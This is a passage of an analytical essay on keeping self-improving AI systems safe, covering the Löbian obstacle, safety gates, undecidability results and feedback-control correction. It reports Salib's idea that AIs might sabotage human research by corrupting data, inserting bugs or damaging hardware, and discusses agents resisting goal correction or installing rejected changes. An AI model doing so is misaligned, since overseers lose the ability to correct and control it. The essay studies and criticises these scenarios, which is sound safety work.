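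Imperfect knowledge turned out to be much less dangerous. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to *ε* = 0.01. Its loss is at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), which is 0.2 out of 10 here, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The error doesn't grow because the agent perfectly preserves its slightly wrong goals. Tětek and colleagues proved similar limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world and for agents that are too impatient.

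Real systems have both kinds of imperfection, and an agent that combines them can deteriorate exponentially even if its choices are only slightly imperfect. The model also leaves out correction by people. Its creators see their results as a reason for more research on how people could correct such systems.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might try to avoid mistakes by building only successors it can prove are safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a logical problem with this approach and named it the Löbian obstacle, after the mathematician Martin Löb.

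The agent is the parent, and its successor is the child. Both use the same proof system, *T*, a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them.

1. The parent acts only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable child that follows the same rule.
2. The parent can't check the child's actions one by one, because it can't predict them. If it could work out every move in advance, the child would be no more capable than the parent.
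3. It has to reason in general terms instead: the child will do only what *T* proves to be safe, so whatever the child does will be safe.
4. This reasoning relies on the principle that if *T* proves an action safe, then the action really is safe. The parent's own rule requires it to prove that principle in *T*.
5. It can't, unless *T* contains a contradiction.

This is because, if *T* could prove that every statement it proves is true, it could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to "*T* never proves that 0 = 1", which means that *T* is consistent, or free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough to do arithmetic.

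Löb's theorem extends this to every statement. *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only when *T* already proves *S*. So the parent can rely on the child's proof that an action is safe only if the parent could have proved it itself, which defeats the purpose of building a child that can work out things the parent can't.

One commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (Soares, 2013) suggested that the parent need only establish that the child will never act without a proof and will pass on the same restriction. But knowing that the child will have a proof isn't enough, because the parent must still infer that the proof's conclusion is true, which is the same inference as in step 4.

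People trust ordinary mathematics without a proof that it is consistent, and a parent could similarly add an axiom saying that everything *T* proves is true. With this stronger system, the parent can trust a child that uses *T*. But the child, which has only *T*, can't approve a grandchild that also uses *T*. If the parent starts with a stack of 100 such axioms, it can approve 100 generations, each with a weaker proof system than the last, so a system that is supposed to improve would lose some of its ability to reason in every generation.

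Researchers wanted an agent that could approve a successor built on the same pattern as itself, which could then approve its own successor, and so on without end. *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent "tiling itself", like a tile that repeats across a floor. The wider problem is that an agent has to judge a smarter successor without knowing its actions. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed that an author can't say exactly what a character smarter than the author would do.

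The work produced several partial solutions. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle and some ways around parts of it. The same year, Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound proof systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent, so trust in successors need not run out after 100 generations. Proving that a system is consistent is weaker than proving that everything it proves is true, but it is enough to trust the system's proof that some definite bad event will never happen, because if the event did happen, the system could confirm this by calculation and would contradict itself. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually learns to trust its own future judgements.

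The obstacle therefore rules out complete trust proved from within the system, but weaker kinds of trust remain possible. How to build a practical agent on any of them remains an open question. Even a perfect solution would only pass on the first agent's definition of "safe" to its successors, and nobody can yet state that definition as a theorem about a neural network's weights.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines an agent that makes errors in predicting which action its future self will find best. In its derivation, an error of a given size adds only that amount to the final result. This is more encouraging than the exponential growth that Tětek and colleagues found, although the two models differ. But the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or there could always be some self-modification that looks slightly better than staying the same.

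A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests avoiding the obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. It might then be easier to show that the AI will have some desirable property. This could well be more practical, but it still requires a way to halt self-modification, because someone has to make sure that it never reaches the fixed part.

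### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

An AI that can't be sure its successor will share its goals might refuse to build one. For this reason, Salib predicts that an AI able to improve itself would probably choose not to. Salib argues that copying the AI's goal into the successor might not solve the problem, because the goal written in an AI's code may differ from the goal it learned.

He imagines an AI that developers rewarded for making paper clips. It made them by bending metal, and came to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster, and learns to value casting. Because it makes more paper clips, it is an improvement by the standard in the code, but it is a disaster by the standard of the first AI, which values bending metal. To pass on its own goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among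 the billions of numbers in its network, which is the interpretability problem that people haven't solved either.

Experiments show that AI systems learn such accidental goals. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half.

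Salib expects an AI to acquire three abilities in this order: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning its successors. To recognise the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a successor is probably harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system produce a misaligned one. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion in a few paragraphs. A sudden, uncontrolled rise in capability would require an AI that is misaligned with people but can solve the alignment problem for itself.

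Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AI had any say in it. When he wrote this in May 2024, GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not very good at machine-learning research, which fitted the order he expected those abilities to arrive in. Claude agents have since become good at some of that research, and they haven't refused to work on their successors. The Claude models that stopped rewriting their own prompts did so because they found nothing left to improve, not because they feared what they might become. Salib could answer that these models don't yet pursue goals of their own in the way his argument requires. If so, the reluctance he predicted offers no protection while developers are handing more and more of the work to AI.

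Critics also object that simple goals are easier to pass on than complicated ones. An AI that wanted only to increase a number stored in a known place could write that goal into its successor exactly, while an AI that cared about human welfare could not. Caution would then deter the AI with the better goal from modifying itself, but not the other. Given Salib's point about learned goals, this objection applies only to an AI whose real goal is simple and that knows what it is. If such an AI appeared, however, it would have the least reason to delay modifying itself.

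Another reply is that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster processors, add memory or connect itself to a calculator. It could also make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. What it learned from these steps might let it take larger ones safely. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but argues that getting it might involve building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. He adds that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Copies could also become competitors if, for example, each one valued only the metal it bent itself.

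The point about factories seems weak in 2026, because an AI that already has access to a large data centre can become more capable by using more of it. Google DeepMind's agents control part of a computing budget.

Competition may matter most. Suppose an AI estimates a 30% chance that its successor will abandon its goals, but a 50% chance that a rival will displace it if it does nothing. Improving itself is then the smaller risk, even though it fully understands the danger. An AI faces the same pressure if its developers intend to replace it with a newer model.

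Salib thinks AIs could resist this pressure better than people can. They might show each other their code to prove what they intend to do, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. Agreement would also be easier because there would be few of them at first. People would probably go on building more capable systems anyway, so he suggests the AIs might also try to stop people, by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AI could save people from building something that destroys them. But developers in that position would have lost control of their own research to systems protecting their own goals.

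### Preserving goals also preserves faults

Even if all these difficulties disappeared and a system kept its goals perfectly, it would keep them whether or not they were good. Everitt and colleagues judge their agents by the original utility function, and assume for that purpose that it captures what people want. If it doesn't, and the designers try to change it, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason it refused to rewrite its goal in the chess example, which is that the new version would do worse by its present standards.

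The same reasoning can defeat an attempt to have the system learn its goals over time. Developers who don't know how to specify human values might build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want. A realistic agent would judge those future changes by its current utility function, and might rewrite itself to stop learning. If it started with a crude idea of helpfulness, it would then keep that idea. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem with exploration. Developers often make an agent try unfamiliar actions in case its view of the world is wrong. Since this usually lowers the score the agent expects, it may remove the behavior.

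The more encouraging result from Tětek and colleagues has the same limit. An agent with slightly wrong goals does no worse at step 1,000 than at step 1, but no better either. They also assumed the error was small in every situation. If a goal is badly wrong in some rare situation, it stays badly wrong there.

Developers could unintentionally build a system that protects its own goals. One participant in the debate over *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thinks this is plausible because people tend to protect what they care about, current models seem to be a bit like people in this way, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't.

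A goal-preserving system would still need a halt before its first self-modification, because developers would have to be sure that its goals were right before letting it change freely. That one round of testing would have to find every serious fault. If developers discovered a fault in round 40 of self-modification, the system might resist the repair, whereas they could halt a system that doesn't protect its goals and train the fault away. Some faults might not appear until then, as in the College Kid Problem, when new abilities take the system into situations that nobody could have tested. Developers could try to make corrigibility one of the preserved goals, but they would have to get that goal right before the first change as well.

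## Could checking each change replace a halt?

Developers who can't rely on a system to preserve its own goals could add a safety gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. If the gate accepted only safe changes, the system could keep improving indefinitely without anyone having to halt it.

### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one of the strictest checks anyone has designed. Its theoretical program, the Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

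The machine starts with problem-solving code and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher works through pairs of rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now beats waiting for a better one. The searcher doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

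A Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, however good the change is. Gödel's work on unprovable truths implies that some improvements may be impossible to prove, and limits on time and memory rule out many more. The Löbian obstacle adds another difficulty when a successor relies on the same proof system. Nobody can yet write axioms for proving that a change to a large neural network will be useful in the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine but doesn't prove anything about the changes it makes.

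A Gödel machine also checks for usefulness, which is the same as safety only if the utility function includes everything people care about. Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard. The machine may also delete its proof searcher if doing so provably increases its reward. So the check doesn't protect people who wrote the wrong utility function, and they can't count on it staying in place.

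### Two conditions for a gate

A practical gate has to judge changes without a complete proof of their consequences. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate could work forever. Let *δ*ₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th change if that change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The gate has to meet two conditions:

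Σ *δ*ₙ < ∞  and  Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. A constant risk of 1% per change fails, because the sum grows without limit. If the risk of the *n*th change falls as 1/*n*², it passes, because the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the risk of the first change. The second condition requires the gate to keep accepting safe changes without limit. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but fails the second.

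Scrivens proved that a statistical classifier cannot meet both conditions if its risk falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, where *p* is greater than 1. A classifier looks at some features of a change and sorts it into "safe" or "unsafe". The cut-off on the Goal Drift Index in SAHOO is a simple example. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any combination of features found among the safe ones also occurs among the unsafe ones. A classifier can then accept fewer unsafe changes only by becoming stricter, and a stricter classifier rejects more safe changes as well. The two rates obey

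TPRₙ ≤ *C* *δ*ₙᵝ

where *C* and *β* depend on the overlap, and *β* is less than 1. If *δ*ₙ shrinks like 1/*n*ᵖ, the limit on TPRₙ shrinks like 1/*n*ᵖᵝ. Under the theorem's assumptions, there is always a valid *β* large enough to make *pβ* greater than 1, and the safe changes that the classifier accepts then have a finite total too.

Scrivens points out a gap in the result. Some risks, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), fall more slowly but still have a finite total, and with these a classifier could in principle meet both conditions. But no developer will run a system for infinitely many rounds, so the finite case is more informative.

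### What a risk budget buys

Suppose developers expect *N* proposals and will accept a total risk of *B*. The most safe changes that any classifier can be expected to accept is

*U* = *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

Δ is the separation between safe and unsafe changes, measured in standard deviations of the classifier's score. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a separation of 1, the two groups overlap so much that a cut-off halfway between their averages would misjudge 31% of each.

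With 100 proposals and a total risk budget of 0.1, each change can carry a risk of 0.001. To reject all but 0.1% of unsafe changes, the classifier's cut-off must be 3.09 standard deviations above their average score. The average safe change scores only 1 standard deviation above the average unsafe one, which leaves it 2.09 below the cut-off, so the classifier accepts about 1.8 of every 100 safe changes.

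| Proposals | Total risk budget | Risk allowed per change | Share of safe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0087% | 87 |

Increasing the number of proposals 100-fold, from 10,000 to a million, less than triples the number of accepted improvements. The figures are also optimistic, because the gains are calculated as if every proposal were safe. If only half of the million proposals were safe, the classifier would accept about 44 improvements. A budget of 1 is also loose, because if all million proposals were unsafe, there would be a 63% chance of at least one getting through. Cutting the budget to 0.1 lowers the last figure in the table from 87 to about 13.

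The separation matters even more than the budget. At a separation of 2, the same classifier could accept about 2,900 of the million changes. Developers can increase the separation by testing each change more thoroughly. If one test separates safe from unsafe changes by 1 standard deviation, the average of 25 independent tests separates them by 5, and the limit rises to about 600,000. The formula therefore gives the limit for a fixed amount of evidence about each change, and developers can raise that limit by taking more time to gather evidence.

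Extra tests help only if they catch problems the other tests miss. Researchers at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Settling for a weaker guarantee

A less demanding gate could limit the share of accepted changes that are bad without capping the total number of bad changes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built such a gate, called TRUST, for agents that edit their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows.

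TRUST runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1, rises when the new version does better and falls when it does worse. TRUST accepts an update when the measure reaches a threshold, such as 20. With that threshold, TRUST has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever accepting an update that is worse by more than a set tolerance, provided the correction for reusing test questions is large enough.

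The usual method is a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher than the current version. In experiments with two language models on question answering and programming, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were actually worse, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

That is a large improvement in reliability, but the guarantee suits mistakes that developers can tolerate repeatedly. If a gate keeps bad updates to 5% of those it accepts, on average up to 50 of the first 1,000 accepted can be bad. This is tolerable if a bad update lowers a test score by a few points, but not if a single one could disable the gate. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes a stricter gate that limits the probability of *ever* accepting an update that doesn't improve the system, but it misses more real improvements. Both gates measure performance on a chosen task, so neither would detect that an update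 that made an agent better at programming also made it less honest.

### A gate that measures distance

Scrivens recommends a different kind of gate, a verifier that accepts a change only if it can establish that the change is safe. If the verifier's reasoning is sound, *δ*ₙ is zero in every round, so the total risk is zero however many changes it accepts.

The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), uses the example of a simulated robot that steers around three circular obstacles using a network of 240 weights. The verifier starts from a version that never hits an obstacle in any of 100 listed situations. The closest this version comes to an obstacle is the margin, *m* = 0.326. Scrivens conservatively estimated *L*, the furthest the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights, at 44.57. Any version whose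 weights lie within *m*/*L* = 0.0073 of the original therefore can't shift its path far enough to hit an obstacle in those situations. The verifier only has to measure the distance between the old and new weights, which takes a hundredth of a millisecond. It accepted all 500 changes in the experiment, and none was unsafe.

The safe region is a ball around the original weights, so a system that keeps improving soon reaches the edge of the ball. Someone then has to check the version at the edge, measure its margin and draw a new ball around it. Over ten such steps, the robot's score rose by about 10%, but in one run the margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05. The optimiser was moving the robot closer to the obstacles, and each new ball tended to be smaller.

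Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers on this robot, and all failed the two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes. Another, retrained as data came in, rejected everything after step 42. But the classifiers were judging changes about 30 times larger than those in the verifier's successful run. At the larger size, the verifier had less than a one in a million chance of accepting a change. Every change inside the ball is safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well there.

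The theory has the same limitation. The theorem covers any rule that accepts or rejects changes, including one that measures distance. The verifier can succeed because the ball contains no unsafe changes, which makes the theorem's assumption of overlap between safe and unsafe changes false inside it. Success depends on having a region that somebody has shown to be safe, and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier confined to the same region could succeed too.

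### The distance check on language models

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, changing only an add-on of 147,456 numbers. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, stayed below twice its normal level. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it.

Scrivens reports that the gate accepts 35.2% of safe changes, which is 50 of the 142 in the test. Trying more changes outside the ball would have lowered that percentage. The formula *m*/*L* would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The cap therefore determined which changes the gate accepted, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the calculation works. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

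A larger experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps. With a safety test of ten harmful prompts, the distance check approved 158 steps, and the model passed the full test at the other 42. Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts. The distance check approved nearly as many steps as before, but the model failed 20 of 49 full tests and was classed as unsafe at the end. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. The result also shows that the distance check can't make up for a poor test, since the first run looked perfect only because its ten prompts didn't detect failures that 50 could.

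For a network this large, nobody can yet calculate a value of *L* that is both guaranteed and useful, so Scrivens estimates it by trying small changes. If the estimate is too low, the ball is too big and the gate can let unsafe changes through. This may have happened in an experiment with a simulated robot arm, where one run in five let through six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

### What the gate has to know in advance

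The impossibility theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes are the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. In a self-improving system, later proposals come from a more capable proposer, which may have learned what the gate accepts. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only for risks that fall faster. A more capable proposer could also make fewer unsafe proposals, which would help the gate.

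Developers can partly control how much safe and unsafe changes overlap. They could let an agent choose only from changes they have already checked, such as switching between 20 approved tools. A classifier might then separate safe changes from unsafe ones perfectly. But the agent would lose most of its freedom to improve, and the developers would have to check combinations of changes as well as single ones.

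The hardest requirement is a definition of "safe". The robot is safe if it avoids the obstacles in 100 listed situations. No comparable list exists for an agent that writes software and sends email, and the College Kid Problem suggests that its new abilities will take it into situations that aren't on any list. Scrivens replies that a classifier is just as limited by its training data. That comparison is fair, but it means neither gate offers a guarantee in new situations.

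### No procedure can check every program

Even with a perfect definition of "safe", a gate that checks each change is limited in what it can decide. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as never revealing a password. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

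*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be right about every candidate. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 on some input, and a better one would output 1. A candidate could run a copy of the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting this candidate would be a mistake because it would be no better than the current agent on that input, and rejecting it would be a mistake because it would be better. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

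This idealises a real problem, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. But a gate can be safe without being right about every candidate. It can reject whatever it can't verify, as a Gödel machine does, although this means giving up some good changes. Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem concerns functions over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

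A gate can also limit how many candidates it considers and how long it runs each one. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can find a candidate that scores better within those limits whenever there is one. They also construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true score. For example, each update might improve an agent's first hour of work, which the gate tests, but make the second hour worse.

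*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that change. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour, then whether a program stays safe after its next change is a property of the program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies to it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will be safe after its next change.

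That conclusion goes further than the proof. Suppose a rule replaces every program with one that never produces output, and that such a program counts as unsafe. The rule meets all the theorem's conditions, yet anyone who knows that the present system is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The theorem is about sorting all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown. A narrower claim does hold, which is that no general procedure can predict whether a successor will be safe if the system may choose any program as its successor, because that is Rice's original problem.

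These results therefore rule out a single check that works for every change when self-modification is unrestricted. They don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, or that nobody could verify a system designed to be easy to verify.

### Systems built to terminate

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can check every possible AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they propose building AI from parts with proven properties, so that it always finishes its computation.

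A neural network with a fixed number of layers is an example, because it does the same amount of computation for every input. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A verifier could in principle try them all, but a 40-character prompt takes up 320 bits, and 2³²⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To reduce the computation, Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any bad one with a harmless default, though someone still has to write the function that recognises a bad output.

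Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop, and the loop may never end even if each step does. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They say termination only makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned, and doesn't make it aligned.

In this argument, "halting" means that a computation finishes, not that self-modification stops. An agent could finish every task within a second and rewrite itself after each one, so all its computations would halt while its self-modification continued. A web server may run for years without finishing and never change its own code. Guaranteed termination makes each version easier to check, but it doesn't stop the system from producing another version. A counter that enforces termination is safe only if the system can't edit it.

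Gumbau Mezquita objects that developers who check one finite system learn nothing about the others it might turn into, and that no algorithm can verify a property across all of them. This is correct, but a gate has to check only one proposed successor at a time, before it starts to run. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a check is possible in principle for a fixed, finite system, though it may take an impractical amount of time.

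### Why a gate needs a halt

Checking successors one at a time works only if the system waits for the result. If the new version runs before the check is complete, nobody yet knows whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita calls the alternative re-certification "with stasis between steps", in which the system stops after each change and resumes only when the check is done. Scrivens's verifier needs a similar wait whenever the system reaches the edge of a ball.

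The system must also obey the gate's verdict. In the mathematics of TRUST, a rejected update leaves the previous version in place, but on a real computer something has to enforce that. If an agent can write directly to the files that hold its own code, it can install a rejected change no matter how accurate the gate is.

An enforced gate therefore includes a small halt, because it can block one change while letting others through. Like a larger halt, it has to cover every layer and work even if the agent tries to get around it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) addresses this for one agent system. Each new release must preserve the safety properties of earlier ones, and there is a machine-checked proof that nothing can bypass the core that controls the agent's actions. That proof applies to the real system only if it describes the software and the machine it runs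 on accurately.

If developers can enforce a gate on every layer, they can also fully halt self-modification by setting the gate to reject every change. Developers who can't halt self-modification therefore can't enforce such a gate either. The gate is still useful because it checks every change without waiting for a person to become suspicious. But if it approves a harmful change by mistake, it will probably approve similar ones, so someone has to be able to stop it from accepting more changes while they find out what went wrong.

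## Could a system be corrected while it keeps changing?

A safety gate is meant to block bad changes before they take effect. Developers could instead let a system change, keep measuring its behavior, and correct it whenever it starts to drift. If correction kept pace with the changes, nobody would need to halt them.

### Steering instead of aiming

Beren Millidge (2025) argues for this approach in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Feedback control means measuring how far something is from its target and using that measurement to adjust it, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

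Millidge imagines a world in which nobody has thought of feedback control. Its engineers try to reach Mars by pointing a rocket in exactly the right direction and not steering it after launch. Turbulence tilts the rocket slightly, it misses Mars by millions of kilometres, and some physicists conclude that humanity can never reach another planet. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure their course on the way and fire thrusters to correct it.

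He thinks much of the theory of AI alignment resembles the imaginary space programme. In that theory, developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts improving itself, then hope those values survive. He agrees that this plan would almost certainly fail. With feedback, the starting values only have to be good enough for correction to work, and he thinks models such as Claude may already meet that standard.

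He also finds it encouraging that a controller can be much simpler than the thing it controls. A thermostat contains no model of air currents, and hunger is a simple signal that guides a complicated animal. People and weaker AI systems might therefore be able to steer an AI they don't fully understand.

The sensors for such a controller would be behavioural tests, interpretability tools and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Its actuators, the means of pushing the system back, could include further training and direct edits to the weights or activations. Developers wouldn't need to know exactly how an actuator works, but they would need to know that it pushes in the right direction. They would also need a target defined precisely enough to measure how far the system is from it.

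Finally, a correction has to take effect soon after a fault appears. Millidge suggests pausing the AI after each round for as long as the developers need to test and repair it. This pause is a halt, and he expects a mostly aligned AI to accept it. If nobody could pause the AI, he thinks people could still take part as long as each round took weeks or months, which is likely if a round involves retraining a model. If rounds were much faster, developers would have to speed up the tests or slow down the self-improvement.

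So even Millidge, who argues for steering, prefers a system that stops between adjustments. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will stop AI progress as a whole, but his advice requires halting only one system.

### How delay defeats correction

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why delay matters so much. Let *x*(*t*) be a system's misalignment after round *t*. Zero is perfect, and positive and negative numbers are errors in opposite directions. For example, an agent at +1 might help with fraud, while an agent at −1 might refuse to do ordinary bookkeeping. Without correction, the misalignment grows by 10% per round. Developers push back with strength *k*, but their measurements are *d* rounds old:

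*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.1*x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

If *k* is 1 and there is no delay, each round removes nine tenths of the misalignment. With a delay of two rounds, the same correction makes the misalignment worse. Suppose the last three measurements were all 1. The first correction brings the misalignment down to 0.1, but the next two are still based on old readings of 1, so they overshoot. The misalignment reaches −2.3 in round 4. The developers respond too late to that as well, and by round 9 it is 4.6.

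A gentler correction could still work, but the range of suitable strengths shrinks as the delay grows:

| Delay in rounds | Values of *k* that bring the misalignment back to zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.1 to 0.116 |
| 10 or more | None |

Below 0.1, the correction is too weak to offset the growth. Above the upper limit, each overshoot is larger than the last. These limits come from a theorem that S. A. Kuruklis published in 1994 and Čermák restates in *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation*. The theorem implies that with a delay of *d* rounds, this kind of correction can work only if the misalignment grows by a factor of less than (*d* + 1)/*d* per round. If it grows by 1% per round, developers can tolerate a delay of up to 99 rounds, but if it doubles, they can't tolerate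 any. For a system that changes hourly, a 14-day test delays correction by 336 rounds, so correction would fail if misalignment grew by even 0.3% per round.

Developers could do better than this simple rule by using their record of past corrections to estimate where the system is now, then responding to that estimate. If they knew exactly how the system changes, this would work with any delay. But an unexpected fault would still grow until it appeared in the measurements, reaching 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds and 117 times after fifty.

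Halting the system avoids the problem because the delay that matters is the number of rounds of self-modification. A two-month test adds no delay if the system makes no changes during the test.

### Unknown dynamics and imperfect sensors

Correcting by estimate requires a good account of how a self-improving system changes, and nobody has one. A commenter on Millidge's post points out that engineers can plot a spacecraft's course because they know the physics, but nobody knows the physics of self-improvement. The commenter thinks that learning it is the hard part and that control theory offers little help. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the study of feedback to AI agents, lists among its open problems how to tell when repeated self-modification will stabilize and how to limit it to prevent runaway objectives.

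Millidge answers that a rough account is enough if the system stays close to its target, where small errors behave predictably. This is often true of machines. But another commenter objects that control theory tends to assume smooth change, while a small modification to an AI could change its behaviour a lot. A modest example is the customer-service agent that behaved steadily for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed.

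A controller also needs the right target and accurate sensors. A third commenter argues that engineers need control theory when they can influence a system only indirectly, but developers can change any weight in a neural network. If developers had a reliable measure of misalignment, they could train the model directly to reduce it. They don't have one, and without it a controller can't correct the system reliably either. For example, a controller that relied on the Goal Drift Index would push a system back towards its original answers even when the new ones were better.

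This objection goes a little too far, because even if developers could measure a self-improving system perfectly, it would keep changing and they would have to correct it repeatedly and in time. But the commenter is right that control theory can't supply the missing measure. Current methods for correcting models are also weak in places. For example, a short round of safety training barely repaired one of the Absolute Zero models.

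Another commenter thinks Millidge misreads the pessimists as claiming that a nearly perfect AI will drift further off course with each round. According to the commenter, they claim that the first AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only because it is too weak to resist. If they are right, forty rounds of successful correction would be little evidence about the forty-first, when the AI might be able to resist.

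### Would the system help to correct itself?

Correction would be much easier if the system cooperated, so Millidge recommends starting with a corrigible model. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that such a model would tend to become more corrigible over time. An agent that preserves its own preferences will pass any distorted idea of what people want on to its successors. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it is slightly wrong about those preferences, it can tell that the overseer would want the next version to get them right, so it helps fix the error.

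Christiano argues that a system that starts out close to corrigible would tend to become more so as it changes. Without corrigibility, a mistake at any step could lead to failure. Researchers call the range of starting points that lead towards corrigibility a *basin of attraction*. Developers would need only to get the first system into this basin, without having to specify human values exactly.

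He thinks the judgements involved are fairly easy. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that a person who presses an off button wants it to turn off, or that people dislike being misled. More capable systems should be better at these predictions. But he says some small changes to a mind would still move it out of the basin, and corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

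Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argued that an almost corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, and that if this effect is strong enough, slow and careful training could lead to safe superintelligence. He would still rather nobody tried, and in *AI Corrigibility Debate* he says AI companies should stop and presents corrigibility as the least bad goal for those that won't.

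In the same debate, he distinguishes a corrigible system from one that people can correct only because it is weak. GPT-5 doesn't resist changes to its weights, he says, because it can't. So the ease of retraining today's models is not evidence that they are in the basin.

### Testing on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) agrees that corrigibility is worth having but doubts that developers can reach it by finding faults and patching them. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The first tests reveal leaks and bad handling, which are easy to fix. Soon the ship passes every test and the shipbuilders can learn nothing more on the lake, although most of the danger remains. To prepare for the storm, they need a theory of how waves,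 salt and wear will strain the ship.

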